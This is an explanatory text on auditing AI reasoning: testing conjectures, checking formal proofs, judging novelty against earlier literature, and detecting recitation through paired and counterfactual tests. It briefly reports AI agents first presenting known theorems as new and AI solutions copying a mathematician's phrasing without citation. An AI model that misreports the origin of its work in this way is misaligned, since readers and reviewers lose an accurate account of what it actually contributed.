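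His conclusion would be doubtful if patients taking fish oil had attacks as easily as patients taking a placebo oil. If their blood became thinner but their attacks stayed the same, the bridging assumption would also be doubtful.

### What later tests found

Researchers in Albany, New York, soon ran a trial in which they gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, exposed their hands to a range of temperatures, and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack at a later visit in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. They concluded that fish oil helps in primary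 but not in secondary Raynaud's.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of the trial as support for his method of joining unconnected literatures.

The trial supports his conclusion only weakly. The researchers give a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five in 11 with one in nine, so a difference at least that large would occur about one time in 20 if the two oils worked equally well. A two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. The researchers also measured finger blood pressure at five temperatures, and the difference they highlight comes from the coldest. None of these measurements concerns viscosity, so the trial could have succeeded even if the bridging assumption was false.

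Later evidence was less encouraging. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from the nutritional supplements. Most of the 20 trials were of poor quality, so the review doesn't show that fish oil is useless either.

The right verdict on the general claim is therefore still "undecided". The narrower claim about primary Raynaud's has one small trial in its favour.

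### Results that a proof can settle

Swanson's conclusion could have been false even if all his facts were true, so somebody had to test it in patients, whereas a new mathematical result needs only a proof.

A recent example concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both involve an enormous number of terms. Mathematicians know efficient shortcuts for the determinant, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, which is written VP ≠ VNP.

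On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, this means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. Both companies translated their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof.

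A proof like this may join ideas that nobody had joined before, but a complete formal version has no untested bridging assumption. Each connection between ideas is itself a proved statement, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps.

The auditor still has to read the formal statement. As NDTV notes, Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, which may not be everything the paper claims. If the file's definition of a calculation allowed only additions, Lean would accept a proof that no such calculation gives the permanent, but that theorem is easy and isn't Valiant's conjecture. The definitions are therefore as important to read as the theorem. Checking small cases also helps, such as confirming that the file's definition of the permanent gives *ad* + *bc* for a two-by-two table.

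Definitions can be hard to get right in this field. In June 2026 the blogger at Computational Complexity (2026) called the subject "very messy to formulate technically" and couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. Five months later, AI had formalised VP ≠ VNP, which concerns polynomials rather than general computer programs.

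Axioms need the same attention, because Lean accepts them without proof. According to its description, Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a machine-verified Lean proof that P ≠ NP, which researchers still regard as an open problem. The project contains no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, but it assumes two axioms that the description presents as classical results with published proofs. A mistake in stating either axiom could make the final theorem worthless without Lean detecting it.

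An auditor should also compare the formal statement with any announcement. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI's published claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was narrower than the one it had first announced.

A trace can move from a theorem to a claim about the world in a single sentence. In the same week as the proofs about the permanent, OpenAI proved that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. This result only covers how the work grows with *n*. The inference "AI training will therefore become cheaper" further assumes that the new method runs efficiently on real machines, as Root.cz also observes. Testing that assumption means running the method on those machines and timing it.

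### Using a theorem in a new setting

Many new ideas in mathematics begin when someone tries a theorem from one area in another. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies what one must show when doing this. The paper describes a system in which language models develop conjectures and try to prove them.

Suppose a theorem has conditions *H* and conclusion *C*, and a model wants to use it to reach a goal ψ about an object *u*, given the assumptions Δ. The model needs a substitution θ that turns *u* into the kind of object the theorem covers. It must then establish two things:

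Δ ⊢ *H*(θ(*u*))

Δ ∪ {*C*(θ(*u*))} ⊢ ψ(*u*)

The symbol ⊢ means that one can derive the right side from the left. The first line requires the theorem's conditions to hold in the new setting, and the second requires its conclusion to lead to the goal.

A continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero somewhere in between. To show that *x*³ + *x* = 1 has a solution between 0 and 1, a model can apply this theorem to *f*(*x*) = *x*³ + *x* − 1. This function is continuous, with *f*(0) = −1 and *f*(1) = 1, so the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem's conclusion is that *f* is zero somewhere between 0 and 1, and at that point *x*³ + *x* = 1.

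The function 1/*x* looks similar, since it is −1 at *x* = −1 and 1 at *x* = 1. But it is never zero, and the theorem doesn't apply because the function is undefined at *x* = 0. PACE's rule against this kind of mistake is that an analogy or a numerical pattern does not by itself establish that a theorem applies. The model has to match the theorem's conditions, its range of values and its "for every" and "for some" clauses to the new case.

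The two requirements are also useful outside mathematics. In the bakery trace, the substitution replaces cars with shoppers. Under the first requirement, shoppers must hold one another up in the way that cars do. Under the second, a smoother flow must mean more customers served per hour, which might not be true if the cashier is already working at full speed.

Miao and colleagues also describe a case in which a result stayed true but stopped supporting the argument. PACE was searching for a fast method of finding the lowest point of certain functions, and its first argument assumed a fixed limit on how sharply they curve. PACE then constructed a function that exceeded the limit, which invalidated the argument but did not refute the conjecture. A weaker limit still held near the lowest point, but using it required a proof that the method never left that region, which PACE later supplied. The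 final result still has a condition that roughly limits how far from the lowest point the method may start.

When the researchers removed the part of PACE that rechecks old results after a revision, its score on this problem fell from 7 to 3 out of 7 with an AI reviewer, and from 6 to 2 with a human one. They scored only one attempt with each version, so some of the drop may be chance.

### Success rates and selection

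In the same study, Miao and colleagues set PACE six open problems in applied mathematics. The reviewers judged one problem fully solved and recorded a gap or a qualification in each of the other five. On all six, they scored PACE higher than simpler ways of using the same model. Given 51 published theorems and lemmas to prove for itself, PACE produced 20 complete proofs.

The success rate of one in six can't be generalized to all open problems, because the researchers chose the six, five of them from a larger collection. To judge any report that AI-generated hypotheses have passed a test, a reader likewise needs to know how many hypotheses the system proposed, how many were selected, how many were tested, and how many the tests confirmed.

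An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. Experts pick the 50 most promising and test them all. The test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of false ones.

| Stage | Hypotheses | True ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,000 | 20 |
| Selected and tested | 50 | 10 |
| Confirmed | 10 | 8 |

The experts can report that 10 of the 50 hypotheses they tested passed, a success rate of 20%, although only 2% of the model's proposals were true. If they write up only 12 of the tests, including all ten successes, the reported rate rises to 83%. Choosing which hypotheses to test is useful, because if they had tested all 1,000, about 65 would have passed, and three quarters of those would have been false (49 false and 16 true). But much of the 20% success rate is due to the experts' choices. To measure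 the model's contribution, they could put hypotheses from another source through the same selection and test.

Swanson's successes also involved a lot of selection. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to rank possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of connections they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came 166th on the migraine list. On a second measure they came 1,512th and 458th. A laboratory that worked down either list from the top would have tested many other ideas first. Swanson and Smalheiser count seven hypotheses in ten years, several of which later research supported. But their software only suggested links, and a person with expert knowledge had to choose among them.

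Selection matters less for a proof. In 2025, The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* described a proof that GPT-5 had found for the mathematician Johannes Schmitt. A single success doesn't show how often the model fails, but if the proof is correct, it remains correct no matter how many other attempts failed. Failed attempts do weaken an experimental result, because a team that tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, should expect one of them to pass.

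### Labelling conjectures

People who check reasoning disagree over what to do with a novel inference that has no evidence yet. Some would reject it, as the checking system SAFE does. This keeps untested assumptions out of answers, but it would have ruled out Swanson's 1986 hypothesis about fish oil. Swanson and Smalheiser say they never meant to "prove" such links, only to draw attention to associations worth investigating. On this view, requiring full support at the start rules out the ideas that most need testing.

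The opposite worry is that people will treat an unlabelled conjecture as a finding, and the fish-oil case gives some support for this worry. In the early report that Swanson quoted, the trial's researchers wrote that fish oil "may improve" tolerance to cold. Their full paper limited the benefit to primary Raynaud's. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser were describing the trial as demonstrating a benefit, without mentioning that limit.

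Other researchers then began using the link to test software. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a program that tries to reproduce it, along with two other "classic" hypotheses, from articles published before 1986. A program that succeeds has reproduced Swanson's conjecture but adds no evidence about patients. A language model trained on enough papers like these could easily recite the link as an established fact.

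Both sides can get most of what they want if the trace keeps the idea and marks it as a conjecture. PACE does something similar by giving its models separate lists of checked premises, exploratory material and unresolved obligations. A result that might apply can guide the search while its missing justification is listed as an obligation, but it can't serve as an established premise until somebody supplies that justification.

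A useful label says what is missing. For the fish-oil claim in 1986 it might have read:

- **Conjecture:** Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.
- **Checked facts:** Fish oil can lower blood viscosity, and some patients have high viscosity.
- **Bridging assumption:** Lowering viscosity by that much would reduce attacks.
- **Would count against it:** A controlled trial in which attacks come on just as easily with fish oil.
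- **Verdict:** Undecided, 1986.

Any claim that rests on the conjecture should be marked "conditional". Without the middle entries, a model could avoid being wrong by labelling every claim a conjecture, and the reader could not tell which ones to test.

Labelling takes time, but only novel inferences and their bridging assumptions need a conjecture label, because it marks a lack of support. In the bakery trace, that means two of the eight claims. Schmitt's labels covered every paragraph of his paper because they recorded whether a person or an AI wrote it. He also linked to the prompts, and The Decoder warned that such detail could become impractical.

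Whatever an inference's label, a person needs more evidence before acting on it when being wrong would do more harm. The baker can let customers in a few at a time for a couple of Saturdays and lose little if the idea is wrong. Someone with severe Raynaud's would risk much more by giving up a prescribed drug for fish oil, and should wait for a larger trial.

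## Checking whether an inference is new

Whether a claim is new is a separate question from whether it is well supported, so novelty needs its own check. Even a computer-checked proof does not show that a theorem is new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics. In *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the reviewers of one chapter likewise approved its proof but left novelty and attribution to a separate judgment.

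Nobody can search everything people have written, so "new" can only mean "absent from the sources searched, up to the date of the search". An auditor should state which sources were searched and when. Most of the evidence below comes from mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a claim is true, leaving only the question of who had it first.

### New compared with what?

A claim can be new in at least three ways:

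- **New to the model:** neither the model's training text nor anything it looked up contained the claim.
- **New to the literature:** nobody has published the claim.
- **New in method:** the route to the claim differs from the known routes, whether or not the claim itself is known.

In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. That version proved a guarantee for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function's slope can change. GPT-5 extended the guarantee to 1.5/*L*. This improved on the version it was given but fell short of the paper's second version, which was already public and had reached 1.75/*L*.

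*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) reports that the original paper was too recent to be in the training text and that Bubeck found no web search in the trace. The result was therefore probably new to the model, but not to the literature. The model's proof was quite different from the one in the original paper's second version and closer to the one in the first, so its method was only partly new.

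A known theorem can also get a new proof. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes how Pharos, a team of AI agents, found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved.

### How to search for earlier work

1. Write down the exact claim, with its conditions.
2. Restate it in the vocabulary of other fields that may have met the same problem.
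3. Look for more general results that would imply it.
4. Search for the method separately from the result.
5. Ask specialists, starting with the people who wrote the closest earlier work.
6. Record the sources, the search terms, the date and the nearest matches.

For the bakery trace, a search for "bakery" and "slip road" would probably find nothing. Engineers call limiting how many users enter a system at once "admission control", and a search for that term might find studies of queues. These studies could also supply the evidence that the bridging assumption lacks.

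The best record of searches like these covers problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On 31 October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Bubeck and colleagues explain that, in practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who co-wrote the paper, asked GPT-5 to search the web for a published solution to each open problem. It found solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. They did not see GPT-5 invent any references, whereas the models that Topaz and colleagues tested without web access did invent some.

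Problem 515 shows why an auditor should restate the claim and look for more general theorems. It concerns a non-polynomial function *f* that a single power series describes everywhere. The question is whether some path to infinity makes the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper contains the answer without mentioning Erdős or his problem.

The paper covers integrals of *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. Log |*f*| is subharmonic, so the paper's theorem covers Erdős's question, but someone searching for his integral would probably have missed it. Sawhney and Sellke also had to check the paper's definitions, because log |*f*| is minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, and the theorem applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows that value.

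Sometimes an earlier result answers a question only after one more step. A partial version of Problem 750 asks for a certain kind of infinite network in which any *m* points include nearly *m*/2 with no links among them. A 1982 paper describes a network of this kind in which any *m* points include nearly *m* that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of these points, so this network answers the question. GPT-5 found the paper and supplied the extra step without further prompting.

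Other answers are in unlikely places. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, some of which already had solutions. According to Liu, Problem 397 was a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search limited to research journals could easily miss a contest question.

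### A search that found no earlier solution

Problem 728 is to find how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with some limits on *a* and *b*. Here *n*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For example, 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!, and 7 + 5 exceeds 10 by 2.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. The website's wording was vague, so people on its forum first had to agree on what Erdős meant. They classed the first AI proof as a partial result. GPT-5.2 Pro then extended that proof's argument, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. The proof shows that for infinitely many *n* the excess can lie between any two fixed positive multiples of log *n*.

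A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, searched the literature and found none for this one. The method was less new, because Carl Pomerance had used a similar strategy in 2015 to study the divisors of closely related numbers. It involves counting the carries when one adds a number to itself in different bases. When forum members asked Pomerance about the AI proof, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and he soon wrote it up. A literature search could have found his 2015 paper, but only a specialist was likely to see that its method could be adapted to this problem.

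An auditor's record for this problem could therefore read: "I found no earlier solution as of 27 January 2026. The nearest work is Pomerance (2015), which treats a fixed gap, not one that grows with *n*." Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have begun posting failed searches for earlier solutions on the Erdős website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate", because it makes an earlier solution less likely without ruling one out.

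### What the counts of solved problems measure

Tao also started a wiki that tracks AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American, citing the wiki, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, so the figure doesn't mean that AI found 100 new proofs.

Other totals need similar care because they can count the same problem or family of results more than once. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a system that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to only seven problems, since a problem may have several parts or variants, and the system unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. According to Liu, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. They came from about 4,000 attempted problems and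 covered 372 families of results. To count the discoveries, a reader should at least start from the 372 families, then check how many were both correct and new.

Adamczewski and Bloom also built a test from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Epoch AI (2026), which maintains the test, lists 17 of the 68 as solved since August, with or without AI. A model trained on those solutions could recite them, so Epoch AI checks models' published knowledge cutoffs. As of 29 October 2026, no model it had tested had a cutoff later than June.

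A model tested on open problems can't recite a complete published solution, unless the people who searched for one missed it. Its solution still might not contain a new idea, because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, a small change to known methods that everyone had overlooked may solve even a famously difficult problem.

### Questions that published papers leave open

The Erdős problems are well known, and many people have searched for their solutions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) looks at more obscure questions. AI agents picked out questions left open in 1,433 functional analysis papers, searched for existing answers and tried to solve the questions for which they found none.

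| Outcome, as labelled by the agents | Records | Source papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 126 | 124 |
| Counterexample | 102 | 101 |
| Partial result | 211 | 185 |
| Conditional result | 14 | 14 |
| Literature had already answered the question | 140 | 137 |
| Literature implied the answer | 116 | 114 |

The two columns differ because one paper can produce several records. An "implied" answer follows from a known theorem once the agent has reformulated the question, as with Erdős's Problem 515.

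The first two and last two rows of the table contain 484 records in which the agents reported a complete answer. In 256 of these, or 53%, the answer was already in the literature, explicitly or by implication. The table leaves out 41 results that had gone to human review. Reviewers verified 31 of them and rejected 10.

The agents assigned these labels themselves, so the true share could be higher or lower. They may have misread some of the theorems they cited, but they probably also missed earlier answers, since their searches were not exhaustive. Acuaviva and Acuaviva therefore treat every claim of novelty as provisional until researchers who know the area have examined it. They needed separate labels for answers from the literature because agents sometimes found a theorem in a paper and at first wrote as if they had proved something new.

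### Problems whose solutions nobody has published

Researchers can test models on problems whose solutions have never been public, rather than search for earlier solutions. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) made the test more formal. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished solutions of at most eight pages, and tried several models on them through a service that retained no data. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because an AI search found a reference from which it followed quickly. Even mathematicians who have just proved something may not know how close published results already come to it.

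The organisers then ran four AI systems on ten problems and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions. Seven problems had at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. The referees also assessed whether each solution contained new ideas or used standard techniques, and whether it gave proper credit.

On three problems, some systems found arguments that differed from the human solution, and one of these arguments, on random differential equations, impressed the referees. But the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. The contributor of Problem 2, in geometry, had already published a solution to an analogous problem, and three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting that proof. Several solutions to this problem reused his phrasing, in places line by line, and his labels for objects, without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would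 have flagged such a submission from a human for plagiarism.

A model therefore can't recite the answer to an unpublished problem, but it may still copy the method. An auditor who searched only for the theorem in Problem 2 would have found nothing, but a search for the proof's unusual terms, such as "T-patterns", would have been much more likely to lead to the earlier paper.

### Automatic novelty checks

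In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) presents AViD Journal, a system that tries to automate the search. It translates the theorems in a paper into Lean and can then run three checks:

1. **Existence.** It searches Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. If it finds no match there, it searches two indexes of published statements, with 9.2 million and 8.07 million entries. A language model judges whether each candidate is equivalent to the theorem, more general, more specific or different. The system ignores the paper itself and anything published later.
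2. **Triviality.** It gives six automatic proof methods between 10 and 30 seconds each. If one of them succeeds, the theorem counts as trivial.
3. **Distance between proofs.** It compares the earlier results that two proofs use.

If one proof uses the set of results *A* and the other uses the set *B*, the distance is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The fraction is the number of results that both proofs use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. For example, if one proof uses results 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other uses 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five results, so the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The system first removes the basic lemmas that almost every proof uses, since these would make unrelated proofs look alike.

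Absence from Mathlib would be a poor test of novelty by itself. Many published theorems have no Lean version, and a routine fact may be missing because an automatic method proves it in seconds.

Searching the library can also make a new theorem look old. AViD counts a theorem as known if its search of Mathlib returns any proved result, because the search engine supplies no similarity score. An engine that searches by meaning often returns something, even when the nearest result is quite different. If the result does match the theorem, the proof may still be new.

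Porto tested the system on papers that had been withdrawn from a preprint server because they duplicated earlier results. The most useful findings were three obstacles:

- A Lean file can compile even if it misstates the original theorem.
- The duplicated results often date from before the preprint era, and the indexes did not cover them.
- The server deletes the source files of withdrawn papers, which makes the test hard to repeat.

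The tests on real papers translated only theorem statements, so they didn't test the comparison of proofs. For now, a match from such a system is a good reason to read the earlier paper, but finding no match is only weak evidence that a result is new.

### Recombination or a major new idea?

Experts may disagree about how new a proof's method is even when they know exactly which earlier results it uses. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős obtained many such pairs from a square grid and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive ε, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model found arbitrarily large arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

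Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They also traced its main ingredients:

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Building the points from a number system with useful algebra | Erdős's grid, in hindsight |
| A counting argument that produces many suitable numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different purpose |
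| An infinite sequence of ever larger number systems that stay under control | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Control over how certain primes factor in those systems | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, among others |
| Letting the number systems grow without limit | Other problems, such as sphere packing, but not this one |

The nine weigh these facts differently. Bloom calls the construction a natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that AI models can have original and ingenious ideas. Jacob Tsimerman, who once tried to build a counterexample from number systems himself, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

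Timothy Gowers at first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. He suggests judging a proof by how much help an expert would need to rediscover it. If the hints take *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

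2^*k* + *t*

The first term accounts for the fact that an expert without hints could try every possible set of them. Three yes-or-no hints allow eight combinations. For the unit distance proof, the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and "try number systems of increasing size". Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, but he adds that a short hint can still be very surprising, and that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

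An auditor can't measure *k* in practice, but can make a table like the one above and ask a specialist which row is new. Here, the new parts are mainly the last row and the combination of all five. Whether they count as a "major new idea" depends partly on the standard used, so the table is more useful to a reader than a label of "novel" or "not novel".

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. She argues that if a human had left out those references, readers would assume the author didn't know the work and had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model that is in some sense familiar with all of it.

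### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search also can't find unpublished work. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Liu notes that people disputed who deserved credit and whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

A finished proof alone isn't enough to settle a dispute over credit. For example, one group may accuse another of adopting its method after hearing about its unpublished work, while the second group denies having seen that work.

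The proof would be compatible with both accounts. Two groups that have read the same papers may well arrive at the same method independently, but a group can also benefit from unpublished work without seeing a page of it. In Gowers's terms, "this method works" is a very short hint, but it could save an enormous amount of searching. Lean can't decide between the accounts, because it checks whether each step follows, not where the idea came from.

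Either way, the result could be new to the published literature, since the first group had not published its work. To find out what the proof drew on, an auditor would need dated drafts, messages, the prompts and logs of any AI agents involved, and the dates of the model's training text. Without these records, the origin of the Navier–Stokes method should be entered as "undecided", however thoroughly a computer has checked the proof. In a real case that Liu describes, researchers raised the possibility that key ideas in ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 came from their own unpublished work.

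## Testing whether a solution was recited

Auditors can rarely see a model's training text, but they can change a problem and check whether the answer changes with it.

Suppose a trace contains this calculation of the café's bill: "A baker's dozen is 13, so four make 52 rolls, and 52 × €0.37 is €19.24." A dictionary confirms the definition, and a calculator confirms the arithmetic. But the model may have seen this exact exercise in training and reproduced its solution line by line. In that case, the correct steps and total would be poor evidence that the model can work out the bill for a different order.

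A model may have memorized only the answer, the whole solution, or a template such as "multiply the quantity by the price". Using a template is hard to distinguish from reaching an applied conclusion, since that also just means applying a known rule. A template causes errors when a problem looks familiar but needs a different method. Changing a number can expose a memorized answer, but exposing a misused template requires changing which method the problem needs.

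Suspicion of recitation is strongest for published tests, because their questions and answers often end up in training text. This is called benchmark contamination, and it can raise a model's score without making the model more capable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason to stop using a popular set of programming tasks.

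### The paired test

The auditor writes two new versions of the problem. One changes the meaning so that the answer should change, and the other is a paraphrase that should have the same answer as the original.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A café orders four baker's dozens of rolls at 37 cents each. What is the bill? | €19.24 |
| Edit | A café orders four dozen rolls at 37 cents each. What is the bill? | €17.76 |
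| Paraphrase | Rolls cost 37 cents each. How much does a café owe for four baker's dozens? | €19.24 |

If the model got the original right, there are four main outcomes:

| Answer to the edit | Answer to the paraphrase | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| €17.76 | €19.24 | The model applied the method, or knows a template that covers both versions |
| €19.24 | €19.24 | It may have recited the solution, or overlooked the edit |
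| €17.76 | Something else | It can use the method, but the new wording threw it off |
| €19.24 | Something else | It probably recited an answer tied to the original wording, which the edit resembles more than the paraphrase does |

If the model answers the edited problem with €17.66, it probably made a multiplication error. Repeating the old answer would suggest recitation, so the auditor should record which wrong answer the model gave. A single run may mislead, so it is better to try several edits and run each more than once.

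Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran both halves of this test in 11 languages. Small models derived from DeepSeek R1 could answer some school maths problems without writing a trace, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models had remembered the answers. They took the problems that each model had solved this way, and either changed one number or paraphrased the text. These are the results for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters:

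| | English, no trace | English, with trace | Swahili, no trace | Swahili, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the old answer after a number changed | 32% | 20% | 37% | 22% |
| Gave the right answer after a paraphrase | 81% | 99% | 83% | 92% |

The models gave the old answer often enough to suggest some memorization, but less often when they wrote a new trace. These figures are probably too high, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, which could account for half of the 20%. The scores also allow ten attempts per question, so a single old answer among them may count as a match. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recomputed their answers.

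### Counterfactual tasks and memorization scores

The paired test grew out of work on counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change a condition that people usually take for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 of these tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 35 is then 63, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over, and a model that answers 62 has added in base 10.

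According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4 scored over 95% on arithmetic in base 10 and under 20% in base 9. Across the 11 tasks, models usually did better than chance on the changed versions but clearly worse than on the normal ones, so their skills seem partly general and partly tied to the usual conditions.

A model could also fail such a task because it ignored or misunderstood the new condition. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that tests only whether the model understood the condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after one such as 28, where the answer should be 30.

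Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned the idea into a score. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what the characters say. A program replaced a statement, or part of one, with another of similar difficulty, then calculated the new solution. The memorization score is

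LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Here Acc is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves, and CR is the share of those solved puzzles that it also solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those after the change. Then Acc is 0.80, CR is 60/80 = 0.75, and the score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.20, meaning that 20 of the 100 puzzles look memorized.

A low score is evidence against recitation only if accuracy is high. A model that solves 10 of the 100 puzzles, and still solves 5 of those 10 after the change, scores 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, but mainly because it fails most of the puzzles to begin with.

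After training on such puzzles, models had memorization scores of around 0.5 on the hardest training puzzles, which had eight characters. But they also got better at puzzles they had never seen. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of new ones. A high memorization score therefore doesn't show that a model can't reason, because memorization and reasoning can increase together.

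### RoR-Bench

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested whether models apply familiar solution templates to problems they don't fit, rather than whether models repeat memorized answers. To build the benchmark, RoR-Bench, 17 annotators collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and children's collections. They changed a key condition in each puzzle, with as little rewording as possible, so that the puzzle needed a different method. They couldn't change only a number, because models cope well with that. Moderators then checked each original and its altered version for errors and ambiguity. RoR-Bench has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

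In the original version of one problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet, but a model following the usual template will still divide 300 by 130.

| Model | Original problems | Edited problems | Edited, with an instruction to read literally |
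|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Models lost an average of 52 percentage points on text problems, and several of the best lost more than 60. Models that wrote long traces did no better on the edited problems than those that didn't.

The last column shows the results of a test of whether the models mistook the edits for typing errors. Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and should be read literally. This reduced the average loss only to 47 points. The instruction also did some harm, because responses began to include needless questions about clear wording, such as what "fair" means in a question about a game. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

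Some of the models might have done better if they had expected trick questions. But giving nine of them five other edited problems with solutions raised their scores by only about 10 points on average.

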